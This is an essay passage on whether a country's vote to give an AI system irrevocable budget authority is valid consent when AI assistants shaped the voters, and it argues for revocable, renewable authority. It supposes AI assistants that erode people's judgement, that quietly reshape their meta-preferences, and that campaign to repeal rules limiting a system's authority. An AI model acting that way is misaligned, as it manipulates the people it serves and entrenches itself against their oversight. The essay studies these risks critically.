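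Consent can also fail without a manipulator. If a faulty boiler fills a clinic with carbon monoxide and a confused patient signs a form agreeing to an operation, his signature doesn't count, even though nobody meant to confuse him. Philosophers have a related dispute about Alfred Mele's example of Chuck, who gradually and deliberately makes himself cruel, and Sally, a kind woman to whom brainwashers give the same cruel values overnight. Most people feel that Sally isn't responsible for what she does next. Some theories explain this by what the manipulators did, and others by how they bypassed Sally's own capacities. De Marco and Cyr compare the two kinds in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. The boiler case supports the second kind, at least about consent. If the approval country's assistants weakened people's ability to judge the proposal, the vote is defective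 whether or not one calls the process manipulation.

### Everyone's preferences come from somewhere

One objection to discounting such consent is that parents, schools and newspapers shaped voters long before any AI assistant did, and if past influence invalidated consent, nobody could consent to anything. The objection is right that nobody has a self free of outside influence whose wishes could settle the matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of autonomy accept this and treat social ties as compatible with directing one's own life.

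Even if every preference has a cause, the influences that shape preferences can differ. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, describes two explanations of why people regard a brainwashing victim as unfree. One is that she lacks ultimate control over what she does, which may be true of everybody. The other is that the manipulation damaged her psychological capacities, which applies only to some people. A good school leaves pupils better able to disagree with their teachers, whereas the approval assistants left people less able to disagree with the assistants.

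The difference is partly an empirical question. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply to Susser and colleagues that nobody can establish without testing that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Researchers could test this for assistants by randomly assigning people to an approval-trained version or one that shows its reasoning, then asking both groups a year later to find the flaws in a bad recommendation. If the groups did equally well, there would be much less reason to treat the approval country's vote as defective.

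The number of influences also matters. Mill worried that a state which ran all the schools would make people alike and establish "a despotism over the mind". He would accept state schools only as one experiment among many competing ones. Parents and churches also want deference, but for different things, and a child who hears all of them has to choose. If one company's assistants advised nearly everyone in the approval country, they would all push voters in the same direction, and the proposal on the ballot would give authority to a system of the same kind.

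### A wiser ruler

Plato thought that people with real knowledge should rule, and an AI system might one day budget far better than any parliament. If so, an objection about how voters came to consent could seem trivial compared with the hospitals the system would build.

Mill replies that people should do some things themselves even if officials would do them better, because doing them trains their judgement. He gives juries and local government as examples, and thinks people without this practice can't keep a free constitution working. His argument is persuasive when the difference in quality is small, but much less so if the system's budgets would save 20,000 lives a year, since few people would accept that many deaths for the sake of civic education.

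But that is a reason to let the system set the budget, not to make its authority irrevocable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the country's own budget is worth 100 a year and the system's is worth 110. Each year there is a 1% chance that the system goes wrong, after which its budgets are worth 50. If the authority is irrevocable, the expected value of the budget in year t is

110 × 0.99^t + 50 × (1 − 0.99^t)

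The expected value falls below 100 in the nineteenth year and keeps falling. If people can remove the system after one bad year and return to their own budget, the expected value stays above 100 in every year. Revocable authority gives them nearly all the benefit and limits the harm from a mistake to one year.

The calculation assumes that people notice the bad year and can still write a budget, and neither is certain. It also leaves out the benefits of permanence, such as lenders' confidence that the next government won't spend recklessly. A defender of the wiser ruler would have to argue that these benefits are large and that the system will stay wise indefinitely, and explain how voters know that it is wise. Voters in the competence country can look at its record, while those in the approval country have mainly a feeling of confidence that the system's training produced.

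### Asking people how they want to change

A system could avoid unwelcome influence by finding out which changes people would welcome. Ashton and Franklin recommend this for recommender systems, and they call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and so would welcome a system that gradually brought about that change. People also care how they are changed. A voter might be happy to trust an assistant more because she had seen it succeed, but not because it had flattered her.

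Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask permission before it shows someone material likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it. The experiment in which people set limits on their own phone use suggests that many have such wishes and would act on them if it were easy. An assistant could ask each user once a year which decisions she wants help with and which she wants to make herself, and its developers could reward it for respecting her answer.

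Carroll and colleagues note some ordinary difficulties. Platforms have a conflict of interest if users want to spend less time on them, and some meta-preferences may be wrong to serve, such as a user's wish for help becoming more obedient to a violent husband.

A more serious difficulty is that a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then change everything else with permission. Ashton and Franklin admit this and say nobody knows how easy it would be. They believe meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which would help over a month but perhaps not over ten years. Even a month with a warm chatbot slightly raised people's intention to seek AI companionship. Asking about meta-meta-preferences wouldn't help, because a system could influence those too. Taylor, in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, describes a similar problem for theories of autonomy,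 in which every act of approval seems to need another to approve it.

A country could stop the regress by recording people's wishes before the assistants arrive. The approval country's vote could then be checked against that record. But this has the drawback of reward lock-in, because it would hold people to early wishes they had good reason to abandon. It would also work for only one generation, since people who grew up with assistants would have no earlier wishes to record.

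### Binding in advance and renewing consent

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before they came within earshot of the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he asked for release. He decided before the influence began, and he expected to be free again once the ship had passed. A country could do something similar if, before assistants were common, it adopted a constitutional rule that no vote may give an AI system authority that later votes can't withdraw. The rule would limit what later generations could vote for, but unlike the referendum, it would leave them more options.

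An absolute ban would still be hard to justify to people who had good reasons to want permanence. The rule could instead require two votes several years apart, with a period before each in which public offices worked without the system. Persuasion whose effects faded within months would then be less likely to decide the result. Dependence built over ten years might last through both votes, and a system that wanted authority could use the time between them to campaign for the rule's repeal.

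Periodic renewal relies less on early foresight. Mill reports that Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian philosopher, thought contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, and that either partner should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring the wish to. Mill thought this too simple, because other people may have built their plans on the arrangement and the person leaving has moral obligations to them. But he didn't think those obligations could require someone to stay however unhappy it made him. In the budget case, they would justify a year's notice before the system lost its authority, so that pensioners and hospitals could prepare, but they wouldn't justify granting that authority permanently.

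Whether the system's authority ends or continues by default would matter a great deal. Carroll and colleagues cite the finding that changing the default on organ-donor forms can greatly increase registrations, because people tend to leave things as they are. The system's authority should therefore end on a fixed date unless people vote to extend it. If it continued unless they voted to cancel it, inertia could keep it in place for decades without anyone consenting again.

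Renewal has the same weakness as Humboldt's right to leave a marriage, which a spouse with no income and nowhere to go may not be able to use. If pensions would stop in the week after a no vote, people would vote yes whatever they thought of the system. The country would have to keep officials who could take over the budget, and publish their alternative before each vote, so that voters had something else to choose.
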